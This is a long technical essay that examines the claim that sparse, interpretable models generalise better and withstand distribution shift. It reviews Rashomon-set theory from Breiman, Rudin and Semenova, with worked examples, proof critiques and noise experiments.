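# Rashomon sets and the claim that sparse, interpretable models generalise better and withstand distribution shift

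## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models have nearly the same accuracy on the same data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model to predict loan default from 23 features of a person's credit history. Six of them, including boosted decision trees, an eight-layer neural network and plain logistic regression, got between 72% and 74% of new cases right. The models relied on the features to different degrees. Scrambling a feature that records how much revolving credit a person has drawn raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% and the boosted trees' by 3%.

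A group of researchers around Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues from such ties that a simple, readable model can usually be found without losing accuracy. This matters in practice because courts, banks and hospitals use black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for a person to follow or that their owners keep secret. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, reported from its April conference that Rudin sees no justification for defaulting to a black box where outcomes are uncertain and an interpretable model performs just as well. This argument often comes with a further claim, that sparse models generalise better and hold up better when the data change.

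### Models, data and shifts

A model is a function that takes a list of features x, such as a borrower's income and missed payments, and returns a prediction of an outcome y, such as default. A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate; other losses are also larger when a model is confident and wrong. A model class is the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from, such as all decision trees of depth five. The algorithm picks a model with low average loss on training data, such as 10,000 past loans, and an analyst then checks it on test data, which are loans not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training and test errors. A tree with a separate leaf for every past borrower makes no training errors but usually has a large gap.

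Outcome noise is the randomness that remains in the outcome, y, when all the inputs are known. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them loses a job. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, contrasts such problems with image recognition, where the picture determines whether it contains a chair. She and her colleagues make their case mainly for noisy tabular data, meaning data in rows and named columns, such as medical or credit records.

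A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a bank advertises to students and gets younger applicants, who default as often as earlier applicants with the same records did. In a concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, as when a recession makes applicants with the same record more likely to default. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, adds that when people define the labels, they can also change the definition. For example, a lender that counts three months of arrears as default may later prefer four. He also points out that a bank learns who repaid only among the applicants it accepted, so its training data differ from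 the population of applicants from the start.

A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data but not after a shift. If one hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the type of machine predicts illness there, but not at a hospital that chooses machines for reasons unrelated to illness. A model's in-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on new data from the training source, and its out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on shifted data.

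### Breiman's two lessons

Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in his 2001 article "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to the same violent incident tell very different stories about it. The two cultures are statisticians who assume a formula for how nature generated the data, and a smaller group who treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman sided with the second group and used the effect to argue against the first. He considered the search for the best linear regression on five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and in general many of them give a squared error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. A statistician could publish any of the three, and the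 choice would change which variables seemed to matter.

Breiman wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". As evidence, he compared single decision trees from CART, an algorithm he had helped to invent, with random forests, in which many trees vote. The forests had lower error on all ten of his data sets. On letter recognition, the error was 3.4% for the forest and 12.4% for the tree. On diabetes data, where even the forest misclassified about a quarter of the cases, the tree's error was only 1.1 percentage points higher. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. The present-day argument starts from his observation that many different models can be about equally accurate, but concludes that a simple model can be enough, partly because, as Rudin replies, CART's trees are far from the best trees.

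### The Rashomon set

Breiman spoke of models with "about the same minimum error rate", and later work put a number on "about". Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from a model class F, a loss function and a training set. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest average loss. The Rashomon set with tolerance ε is then

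R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the loss is 0–1, the lowest training error in F is 27% and ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F with a training error of 28% or less.

Changing the model class F can remove a model from the Rashomon set even if the model remains in F. Suppose the best linear rule has 27% error and a boosted ensemble has 25%. A linear rule with 27.5% error is in the Rashomon set of linear rules, but not in that of a wider class containing both kinds of model, because the ensemble lowers the cutoff to 26%. Membership in the Rashomon set is therefore strong evidence in a simple model's favour only if F also contains the complex competitors.

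The choice of loss also affects which models belong to the set. Two models can make the same number of errors while one gives much worse probabilities, and a loss that scores probabilities will separate them. Some definitions also penalise size. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, allow a penalty, so that the quantity to minimise becomes L(f) + λΩ(f), where Ω could count a tree's leaves. With λ = 0.01 per leaf and ε = 0.02, a tree exactly as accurate as the best one but with three more leaves is excluded. Such a set favours sparse models by construction, so citing their presence in it as a discovery about the data would be circular.

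Hsu and colleagues give 1–3% of accuracy as a typical tolerance. Even a 1% tolerance can admit many models. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, cites more than 1,000 sparse trees within 1% of the optimum on the COMPAS data, which concern whether criminal defendants reoffended. At ε = 0 only models tied for the best remain, and at a large enough ε the set is the whole class. "No cost in accuracy" therefore means a drop of at most ε, and whether one percentage point is negligible depends on what the model is used to decide.

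The definition above uses training loss, so a badly overfitted tree can belong to the Rashomon set. Hsu and colleagues use "true Rashomon set" only for the version based on expected loss over the whole population, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses average loss on held-out validation data. Only these two versions directly concern performance on new cases.

### Sparse and interpretable

A sparse model is one with few parts, but researchers differ on which parts they count. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) call a model k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of the n input features. Researchers usually count non-zero coefficients in linear models, leaves in decision trees, and the weights that remain after pruning in neural networks.

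A model can be sparse by one of these counts and not by another. Rudin and colleagues show a tree for the credit data with seven leaves and six splits, so it can use at most six features. But a tree with 100 leaves could split only on age, and a network with nine tenths of its weights removed may still respond to every input. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, described his own scorecard in a comment printed with Breiman's article. It used 27 characteristics of a borrower but 162 coefficients, because it divided each characteristic into intervals and gave the intervals their own weights. The choice of count matters most under distribution shift, because a change in one feature alone cannot affect a model that ignores that feature. Having few leaves or weights does not by itself provide this protection.

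Sparsity is also different from interpretability. In the strict sense, a model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its whole computation. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define interpretability more loosely, as domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand, and they say sparsity is often one component. They question whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Hoadley, by contrast, called his firm's larger products very interpretable, though some used up to 100 characteristics.

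The distinction between sparsity and interpretability affects what counts as evidence. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues write that "there is almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", particularly for extremely small models, but they find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A readable scorecard that performs as well as a neural network supports the case for interpretable models, but it supports the case for sparse models only to the extent that the scorecard is sparse.

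### Four claims in one

The argument for simple models bundles four claims:

1. Among the models that predict about as well as the best, at least one is simple.
2. A learner can find such a model in reasonable time.
3. Sparser models do better than denser ones on new data from the same source.
4. Under a distribution shift, sparser models lose less accuracy than denser ones, or end up with more.

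Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others, except that a model must exist for anyone to find it.

Rudin and colleagues argue that simple, accurate models exist: "Because there are many good functions, some of these functions are simple." This doesn't follow from the number of good models alone, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated ones. Semenova and colleagues are more careful, and prove existence only under stated assumptions about how well simple functions approximate complex ones. The claim's defenders also name a case where it fails, in which a complicated function determines the labels without noise and the set of good models can be extremely small. Some of the field never accepted the general claim. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, for example, assumes that deep networks and random forests "typically achieve higher accuracy than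 simpler interpretable models".

Finding these models is a separate difficulty. Semenova and colleagues note that finding optimal sparse trees, rule lists and similar models can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Rudin writes that, in practice, "we can find accurate, sparse, trees within seconds or minutes". The seven-leaf credit tree took 8.1 seconds. But according to Rudin and colleagues, CART, still a standard tool, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set. An analyst using ordinary software can therefore fail to find a good small tree and wrongly conclude that none exists.

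Hsu and colleagues assert the third claim in passing, during an argument about privacy: "sparse models often generalize better than their non-regularized counterparts". They cite textbooks and earlier theory for it and do not test it at that point. Semenova and colleagues write of "better generalization guarantees", which is a weaker claim, because such a guarantee only limits how far test error can exceed training error. A model that is wrong 40% of the time on both has no gap. The third claim requires sparse models to make fewer mistakes on new cases than their non-regularized counterparts, so equal accuracy, which is enough for the existence claim, does not establish it.

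Aaronson and colleagues give the clearest current statement of the fourth claim, that "sparse hypotheses will generalize from a training to a test distribution", provided the two distributions overlap sufficiently on the features that determine the outcome and on those the model uses. Hand had argued something similar twenty years earlier, on different grounds. He suggested that elaborate models fit the fine detail of the training population, and that the coarse features are "more likely to persist than the smaller features". His simple model, however, was linear discriminant analysis, a linear rule that is simple in form but not sparse in Aaronson's sense, because it ordinarily gives a weight to every input.

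### Losing less and scoring higher

"Better under shift" can mean a higher score on the shifted data or a smaller drop from the unshifted score. Suppose a dense model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and a sparse model's from 70% to 69%. The sparse model has lost less, but the dense model is still 11 points ahead. A rule that gives everyone the same answer may lose nothing. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), a test of a neural network for tabular data, calls the score itself "performance" and its percentage change from the unshifted score "robustness". By that measure the dense model's robustness is −11% and the sparse model's is −1%, so anyone choosing between them on robustness alone would pick the less accurate model.

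The two readings nearly coincide for models that start with similar accuracy. If two models are within ε of each other in in-distribution accuracy, the gap between their drops in accuracy and the gap between their accuracies after the shift can differ by at most ε. Comparing two members of one Rashomon set (in the population version) is therefore more informative than comparing some small model with some large one.

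In Hand's main example, the two models do not start level. Using records of two-year personal loans from a major UK bank, he trained a decision tree and the linear rule on every other customer among the first 5,000, then tracked both up to the 60,000th. The tree began with the lower misclassification cost, and its lead became visibly smaller from around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until roughly then, because it takes two years to learn how a two-year loan ends. The linear rule's performance declined less, but this does not show that it did better than the tree. In *Comment*, a reply to Hand, Stine agreed with many of the criticisms but had expected "a rich portfolio of examples" of complex models failing.

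Hoadley's scorecard is evidence, from one lender's data, against the claim that smaller models score higher on later samples. Fair, Isaac kept its models small, typically about 15 characteristics, partly so that they would keep working over time. Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test sample, and he chose the smallest. He also had samples from one, two and three years later, which he called rare, and the 27-characteristic card beat a more traditional, smaller one on all four samples. He didn't report the margins, so the comparison doesn't show which card's performance fell less over time.

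## Why a large set of good models often contains a simple one

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simpler model. Roughly, if simple models are scattered evenly enough among the complex ones, a wide enough set of good models has to include some simple ones. The 2019 version has further theorems and replies to some objections.

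### Rashomon volume and Rashomon ratio

The Rashomon volume is the size of the Rashomon set. In a finite model class it can be a count of the set's members. In an infinite class, such as linear models with real-valued coefficients, it is an area or volume in the space of coefficients, and an analyst may weight some models more than others. The Rashomon ratio compares this with the whole class:

ratio(ε) = volume of R(ε) / volume of F.

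With equal weights, the ratio is the chance that a model drawn at random from F is a good one.

For example, a lender approves everyone whose income reaches some cut-off, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. Applicants below 45,000 repay 25% of the time, those above repay 75% of the time, and the training data match these rates exactly. The complex class F2 has 101 rules, one for each cut-off in whole thousands. The simpler class F1 has the 11 rules whose cut-off is a multiple of 10,000. The best cut-off is 45,000, with an error of 25%. Each move of 1,000 away from it changes the decision for 1% of applicants and adds half a point of error. With a tolerance of six points, the Rashomon set contains the cut-offs from 33,000 to 57,000, so its volume is 25 and its ratio is 25/101, or about 25%. Two of these cut-offs, 40,000 and 50,000, are also in F1.

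### The packing argument

The argument uses a distance between models, which for the lender can be the percentage of applicants on whom two rules disagree. The cut-offs 40,000 and 45,000 give different decisions for 5% of applicants, so they are five points apart. A ball of radius δ around a model contains every model in the class within distance δ of it. The approximation assumption is that every model in the complex class has a member of the simpler class within distance δ. Here δ is five points, because no cut-off is more than 5,000 from a multiple of 10,000.

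Suppose we pick as many models as possible from the Rashomon set so that any two are more than 2δ apart. The number we can pick is the packing number. Balls of radius δ around these models cannot overlap, and each contains a simple model by the approximation assumption, so these simple models are all different. Semenova and colleagues conclude that the number of simple models in the Rashomon set is at least the packing number. A set that stretches further across the class has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

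The last step of the published proof has a gap. The centre of each ball is in the Rashomon set, but a ball around a model near the edge extends beyond the set, so the simple model in that ball may lie outside it. At a tolerance of six points, the lender's set has a packing number of three (for example, 33,000, 44,000 and 55,000) but contains only two simple rules. At a tolerance of two points, the set contains the nine cut-offs from 41,000 to 49,000, none of which is a simple rule, although all are within five points of one.

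The theorem's other condition, that the loss is smooth (K-Lipschitz), can close the gap. Under this condition, moving a distance δ changes the loss by at most Kδ, so a simple model within δ of a member of R(ε) belongs to the slightly larger set R(ε + Kδ). To stay within the original tolerance, one can take the centres only from R(ε − Kδ), which keeps every ball inside R(ε). In the example, K is 0.5 and Kδ is 2.5 points, so the centres have to come from the cut-offs between 38,000 and 52,000. Two centres fit in that range, which matches the two simple rules in the set.

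The repaired argument gives a guarantee only if Kδ is at most ε, which is a demanding condition. Two classifiers that disagree on 1% of cases can differ in error by one percentage point. So if we know nothing else about the data, guaranteeing a simple model within a one-point tolerance requires one that agrees with the best complex model on at least 99% of cases. Noise in the outcomes relaxes this requirement, because changing a prediction adds little expected error when both outcomes are almost equally likely.

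### The guarantee for new data

Another of their theorems concerns the simple model's performance on new cases. Let T(f) be a model's average loss over the whole population, as opposed to its training loss L(f), and let f* be the model in F2 with the lowest T. Suppose that F1 is finite, that losses lie between 0 and b, and that at least one member of F1 has a population loss within ε of T(f*). Let g be the member of F1 with the lowest training loss on n cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

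T(f*) − b√[(ln|F1| + ln(2/α)) / 2n] ≤ L(g) ≤ T(f*) + ε + b√[ln(1/α) / 2n].

The analyst does not need to know which simple model is the good one. They might have 10,000 training cases and 100,000 simple models, with a tolerance of one percentage point and α = 1%. If the best complex model would be wrong on 27% of new cases, the best simple model's training error would lie between 24.1% and 29.5%.

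The left-hand side comes from a standard result about choosing from a finite class. The more models an analyst tries, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training cases by luck. With 100,000 models to choose from, the chosen model's population error exceeds its training error by at most 2.9 points, again with high probability. With 10³⁰ models, the bound is 6.1 points. The simple model has the better guarantee in this sense, because the bound depends on the size of the class the analyst searched. The analyst must fix F1 before looking at the data, because a simple model picked from the large class afterwards gets only the large class's bound.

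For infinite classes, Semenova and colleagues replace the count of models with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a class can fit random labels. Each simple model in the packing argument then has a generalisation gap of at most 2K times the complexity of F1, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The 2019 version extends nearly the same guarantee to every model in the complex class's Rashomon set, with an extra 2Kδ added to the bound. So if the simple models approximate the complex ones closely, these bounds give little reason to expect the simple member of the set to have a smaller gap than its complex neighbours.

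A further theorem links the guarantee to the Rashomon ratio by treating F1 as a random sample from F2. If a share r of the models in F2 are good, the chance that F1 contains none of them is at most (1 − r)^|F1|. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% is enough for the whole guarantee to hold with 99% probability; with 1,000, the ratio needed is 0.53%. The authors call the random draw artificial, since nobody chooses a simple class that way, and offer it as a stand-in for a simple class that is spread evenly through a complex one. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) builds on this theorem, using the same kind of condition to argue that a faithful and useful explanation of a model exists.

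### Measurements on 38 data sets

Semenova and colleagues tested whether large ratios go together with good simple models on 38 classification data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Most had 15 to 25 features. They ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) on each data set, and counted logistic regression and CART as the simpler methods.

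Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of all five classes together, so they used decision trees of depth seven instead. For each training split, they generated 250,000 trees with random splits and used the training data to label each tree's 128 leaves. A tree qualified if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five algorithms reached. Randomly assigned leaf labels would match these labels with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so they multiplied the share of qualifying trees by this probability.

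The resulting ratios are tiny. Here, 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸% counts as large and anything up to 10⁻⁴⁰% as small. Thirteen of the 38 ratios were too small to measure because none of the sampled trees qualified. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of one another, and training and test accuracy also differed by no more than about five points. But a large ratio was not necessary for good performance, since all five algorithms also did well on banknote authentication and on telling handwritten fours from nines, where the ratio was small or too small to measure. On two other data sets with unmeasurable ratios, the algorithms' results varied widely.

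The figures are easier to interpret without the factor of 2⁻¹²⁸, which is the same for every data set:

| Data set | Reported ratio | Share of sampled trees that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card, Student, Survival | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷% | 100% |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷% | 75% |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷% | 47% |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁹% | 0.8% |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.03% |

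On the three data sets at the top, every tree with random splits came within five points of the best model, so we would expect five trained algorithms to do so too. This five-point tolerance is also wider than the 1–3% that Hsu and colleagues call typical. If the more common outcome occurs in 78% of cases and the best model is right in 82%, a rule that ignores every input and always predicts that outcome is within five points of the best model.

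The absolute values of the ratios mean little because the procedure understates them by an unknown factor. It never tries other labels for a leaf, even when no training case reaches that leaf and its label cannot affect the training error. The paper acknowledges that its sampling method dictates the order of magnitude, and it uses the ratios only to compare data sets. Even the largest ratio is about 34 orders of magnitude below the 0.0053% in the random-draw theorem, so the experiment does not show that any data set meets that condition. The experiment also did not measure δ or the packing number. The 2019 version describes such correlations as evidence, though not proof, that the theorems' premises roughly hold in practice.

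They advise running several standard algorithms and, if these perform alike on new data, making the effort to search for a simpler model. This is sensible, but if logistic regression and CART are among the algorithms that perform alike, the analyst already has a fairly simple model and the remaining question is whether a still sparser one would be good enough.

### Size is not enough

A Rashomon set can have many members and still be narrow. If the lender sets cut-offs to the nearest dollar, the set with a two-point tolerance has 8,001 members, from $41,000 to $49,000, but still contains no multiple of $10,000. The extra rules disagree with one another on a handful of applicants, so they raise the count without making the set wide enough to hold another ball.

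Most members of a large set also tend to lie at its edge. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats a model as any pattern of answers on N records and proves that, for tolerances that are not too large, nearly all members of the set perform almost as badly as the tolerance allows as N grows. Such models cannot be the centres of balls in the repaired packing argument, so the number of models in a set may be a poor guide to how many balls fit inside it.

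Linear regression provides a cleaner counterexample. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, Semenova and colleagues calculate the Rashomon set's volume exactly. The set is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients, and its volume depends on the inputs, the penalty and the tolerance, but not on the outcomes. Suppose there are two features, each coefficient may range from −2 to 2, and the set is a circle of radius 0.5. If the best coefficients are (1, 0), the set contains a model that uses only one feature. If they are (1, 1), every model in the set uses both. The Rashomon ratio is about 5% in either case. The two cases differ in whether a one-feature model lies close to the good ones, which is the approximation assumption.

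The ratio also depends on how an analyst describes the data and the class. If the lender adds nine features unrelated to repayment and allows cut-offs on those too, the class grows to 1,010 rules and the ratio at a six-point tolerance drops from 25% to 2.5%, but the set still contains the same two simple rules. On the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, Semenova and colleagues found that adding irrelevant features lowered the ratio and adding copies of the six most useful ones raised it. In the 2019 version, they increased the depth of trees, or the degree of polynomials, on 52 data sets. As the class grew, the training error fell first, then the ratio fell once the error had levelled off. They suggest choosing the class at the bend between the two phases.

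Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, generalise the objection. In an infinite class of models, the ratio depends on how one weights the models, a choice they call largely arbitrary. They spread linear classifiers evenly over a sphere and applied them to data from two bell-shaped classes. The ratio never fell below about 0.36 with one feature or 0.18 with two. For a small neural network on the Iris flower data, they calculated a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁰. These figures and the 10⁻³⁹ from the tree experiments (the same number as 10⁻³⁷%) are not on a common scale. Coupkova and Boutin also use the ratio to show that one can sometimes replace training with picking the best of a few random classifiers. At a ratio of 0.18, 24 random draws give a 99% chance of at least one good model, though it need not be simple.

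The 2019 version already addresses part of this problem with a "pattern Rashomon ratio", which counts two models as one if they give the same answers on all the training data. Entering age in both years and days then no longer inflates the count. But the paper also shows that once a class is flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of answers, the ratio depends only on the number of cases and the tolerance. For 100 cases and a tolerance of 5%, it is about 6 × 10⁻²³ whatever the data, so it cannot be used to tell an easy problem from a hard one.

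### How close are the simple models, and how simple?

The argument therefore depends mostly on the approximation assumption. Rudin and colleagues call it reasonable because sparse trees approximate deeper ones and any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. The second point is true but doesn't help much, because the equivalent tree may be far too deep to read. Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result for functions made of N constant pieces, which include trees. For smooth targets with d inputs, the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes twice as many pieces with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten. A small tree may be much more accurate on real data than this bound implies, for instance if only two of the ten inputs matter, but its accuracy then depends on that property of the data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge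 in the 2019 version that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice.

"Simpler" also has a technical meaning in these theorems. In the random-draw theorem it means only that the class has fewer members, as a footnote in the 2019 version states. A random sample of 1,000 neural networks from a larger class would count as simpler, though each network would be as hard to read as before. Elsewhere the paper uses standard measures of how flexible a class is, which do not measure readability either. Its examples of simple classes are readable ones, such as single trees and scoring systems, which are linear models with a few whole-number coefficients. The proof allows such a class, but anyone who wants a readable model has to show that the readable class, and not just some smaller one, comes within δ of the good models.

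### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Rudin concludes from this theory that Breiman's two lessons are incompatible, because the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. She limits this claim to cases where there is enough noise to produce a large Rashomon set and the simpler model class can represent the complex one well enough.

She illustrates this with a ball around a polynomial of degree p. The ball contains smoother functions and, if it is large enough, polynomials of lower degree. The lower the degree, the larger the ball must be. By a bound that Semenova and colleagues cite, a polynomial of degree eight can match x¹⁰ to within 0.002 everywhere between −1 and 1. For degree six the bound is about 0.02, and for degree four about 0.11. A moderately large Rashomon set is therefore a good reason to expect that one can trim a model, but a weaker reason to expect that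 one can replace a forest with a seven-leaf tree.

Rudin gives two explanations for why Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity. He judged decision trees by CART, which chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. His other standard of simplicity was the linear model. In a linear model, the risk of reoffending has to change with age at a constant rate, when it should fall and then level off. A generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, can represent that. Rudin counts such models as simple, along with anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. On the loan-default data, Rudin and colleagues fitted an additive model with 11 of the 23 features in about three seconds. It got 72.3% of test cases right, compared with 72.2% for the eight-layer neural network.

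The point about CART is sound, and models like this one are better evidence than the theorems, since finding a simple model proves that one exists, though only for that data set. Rudin adds two cases from industry. Hoadley's credit scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the test sample. Breiman replied that the firm's algorithm was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm. In her own work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, which began in 2007, boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. In both cases a readable model did at least as well as a complex one, though Hoadley's scorecard, with its 162 coefficients, was hardly sparse.

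The approximation assumption is easier to satisfy if "simple" covers curves as well as straight lines. This helps Rudin's case for interpretable models more than the case for sparse ones. The wider definition doesn't refute all of Breiman's evidence. His forests beat CART by nine points on letter recognition, a problem with little noise, where Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker.

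## Why noisy data produce many good models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that outcome noise can lead to a large Rashomon ratio. Noise makes a model's loss more variable, which widens the generalisation gap. An analyst notices the gap and restricts the model class, and good models make up a larger share of the restricted class. The paper gives a theorem for every step except the analyst's decision.

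### From noise to a wider generalisation gap

They model noise by flipping each yes-or-no label with a probability ρ below one half. A model that was wrong on a share e of the original cases is then wrong on a share

e_ρ = (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ

of the noisy ones, since a flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If ρ is 20%, a model with 10% error goes to 26%. The variance of its 0–1 loss, e(1 − e), goes from 0.09 to 0.19. They prove that this variance rises with ρ for any model that does better than chance, and prove similar results for flip rates that vary with the inputs.

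Label noise also shrinks the differences between models' error rates. If a complex model has 10% error and a simple one 15%, flipping 20% of the labels raises their errors to 26% and 29%, so the gap falls from five points to three. In general, if a simple model trails by D points on clean labels, it trails by (1 − 2ρ)D on noisy ones, and it joins the population version of the Rashomon set once this gap is at most ε. The set can grow this way without an analyst's intervention or overfitting, but the effect is limited. With a tolerance of one point, a model that trailed by two points enters the set at 25% noise, but one that trailed by ten enters only at 45%.

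To link variance to the generalisation gap, they bound the difference between a model's population loss T(f) and its training loss L(f). With probability at least 1 − α, every model in a finite true Rashomon set R satisfies

T(f) − L(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(|R|/α) + √[(2σ²/n) ln(|R|/α)],

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest loss variance in the set. Suppose the set has a million models, the worst with 10% error, and there are 1,000 cases. With α = 1%, the bound is 7.0 points. If we flip 20% of the labels and keep the same set, it is 9.6 points.

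A higher upper bound gives reason to expect a wider gap but does not prove one, because the bound can rise while the gap stays the same. The variance also cannot exceed 0.25. Where models are already wrong 27% of the time, it is 0.20, so further noise can raise the square-root term by at most 13%. Experiments on four data sets provide more direct evidence. Semenova and colleagues fixed the depth of CART trees and added noise, and the gap between training and validation accuracy widened.

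### The analyst's decision

A wide gap leads to a simpler model only if someone responds to it by limiting a tree's depth, strengthening a penalty or switching to a simpler kind of model. Semenova and colleagues simulated an analyst who chooses the depth of a CART tree by cross-validation, which means testing each depth on parts of the training data held back from fitting. They tried noise levels from 0 to 25%, with 25 random draws at each, and the chosen depth fell as the noise rose.

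Analysts could also respond to noise by collecting more data or by averaging many trees, as a random forest does. Averaging reduces the variance but makes the model harder to read. In a parallel experiment with boosted trees, the best number of trees also fell as noise increased, but the search covered ensembles of 5 to 150 trees, and a smaller ensemble may still be a black box. Noise therefore gives analysts a reason to prefer less flexible models, but those models are not necessarily readable.

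### Why the restricted class has a larger ratio

For the last link, they consider complete decision trees on yes-or-no features and argue that the Rashomon ratio is larger at depth d than at depth d + 1. They assume that every leaf of every good tree classifies at least εn more training cases correctly than incorrectly. They also assume that some features are so uninformative that no tree built from them alone is good. (There is a mild limit on the number of features too.)

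Most of the effect comes from counting leaf labels. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so each arrangement of splits can be labelled in 2^(2^d) ways, and under the assumption about leaves, essentially only one of these can be good. Going from depth three to depth four raises the number of labellings from 256 to 65,536. Nearly all the extra trees have leaves whose labels contradict the data, and no sensible algorithm would return them. Limiting the depth raises the ratio by removing these trees, but it does not create any new good simple models.

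The assumption about leaves is also demanding. For a tree of depth d with training error L, summing the surplus of correct answers over all the leaves shows that 2^d cannot exceed (1 − 2L)/ε. With a tolerance ε of five percentage points, the assumption fails beyond depth four on every data set, and beyond depth three when the error is 28%. Noise therefore makes the assumption harder to satisfy, although Semenova and colleagues call both assumptions typical in practice.

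The proof also has a gap. It counts every tree with at least one informative feature and sensible leaf labels as good, but the assumptions only show that every good tree has these properties. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later called such trees "grounded". On 19 data sets, at least 95% of the good trees used an informative feature. This does not fill the gap, because the proof requires the converse, that grounded trees are good.

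The measurements support the conclusion better than the proof does. Semenova and colleagues found that the Rashomon ratio fell on 14 data sets as tree depth grew from one to seven. For linear models on six data sets, the share of answer patterns that were good fell as the number of non-zero coefficients grew from one to four. They then use the packing argument to suggest that a still simpler model may also be good. But if the ratio rose only because bad models left the class, the rise is weak evidence that a simpler good model exists.

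### Noise in the inputs

For ridge regression, a proof links noise to the Rashomon ratio without depending on an analyst's choices, but the noise is in the inputs rather than the outcomes. If every feature receives independent normal noise with variance λ, the expected squared error of a model with coefficients w rises by λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression already adds a penalty of C‖w‖², so the noise has the same effect as raising C to C + λ.

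The authors take the model class to be all coefficients with ‖w‖² at most L_max/C, where L_max is the largest loss worth considering. A stronger penalty therefore shrinks the class. With m features, the Rashomon ratio is

(ε/L_max)^(m/2) × ∏ √[(C + λ)/(sᵢ² + C + λ)],

where sᵢ measures the spread of the inputs in direction i. Each factor with a non-zero spread grows with λ, so more noise gives a larger ratio.

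The Rashomon set itself shrinks, as the paper notes. For two features with s² = 1, a penalty of C = 0.1 and a tolerance of a tenth of L_max, noise with λ = 0.9 raises the Rashomon ratio from 0.9% to 5%, because the set loses 45% of its area while the class loses 90%. The remaining good models are not sparse, since a ridge penalty shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

### Experiments with added label noise

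Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set while the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues tested this on 12 data sets with sparse decision trees of depth four. They randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeated the flipping 25 times at each noise level, and listed all the good trees each time. On average, adding noise increased both the number of good trees and the number of distinct patterns of predictions among them.

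They also measured pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two such patterns disagree. It tended to rise with noise on most of the data sets but stayed about the same on the FICO credit data and a survey about visiting bars, possibly because these were already noisy. They prove that pattern diversity is at most 2(L + ε)(1 − L − ε) + 2ε, where L is the lowest training error and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of three percentage points, this limit is 21% when the best model has 5% error and 46% when it has 25%. They have no lower bound, so the theory allows disagreement to increase with noise but does not show that it must.

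Boner and colleagues got a different result when they charged trees for their size. They combined 150 noisy copies of each data set into one training set, added a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, and kept the trees within 5% of the best total score. These are the numbers of good trees:

| Labels flipped | All 23 data sets | Nine recidivism and finance data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,306 | 905 |
| 10% | 1,531 | 919 |
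| 20% | 1,372 | 868 |
| 30% | 1,030 | 417 |

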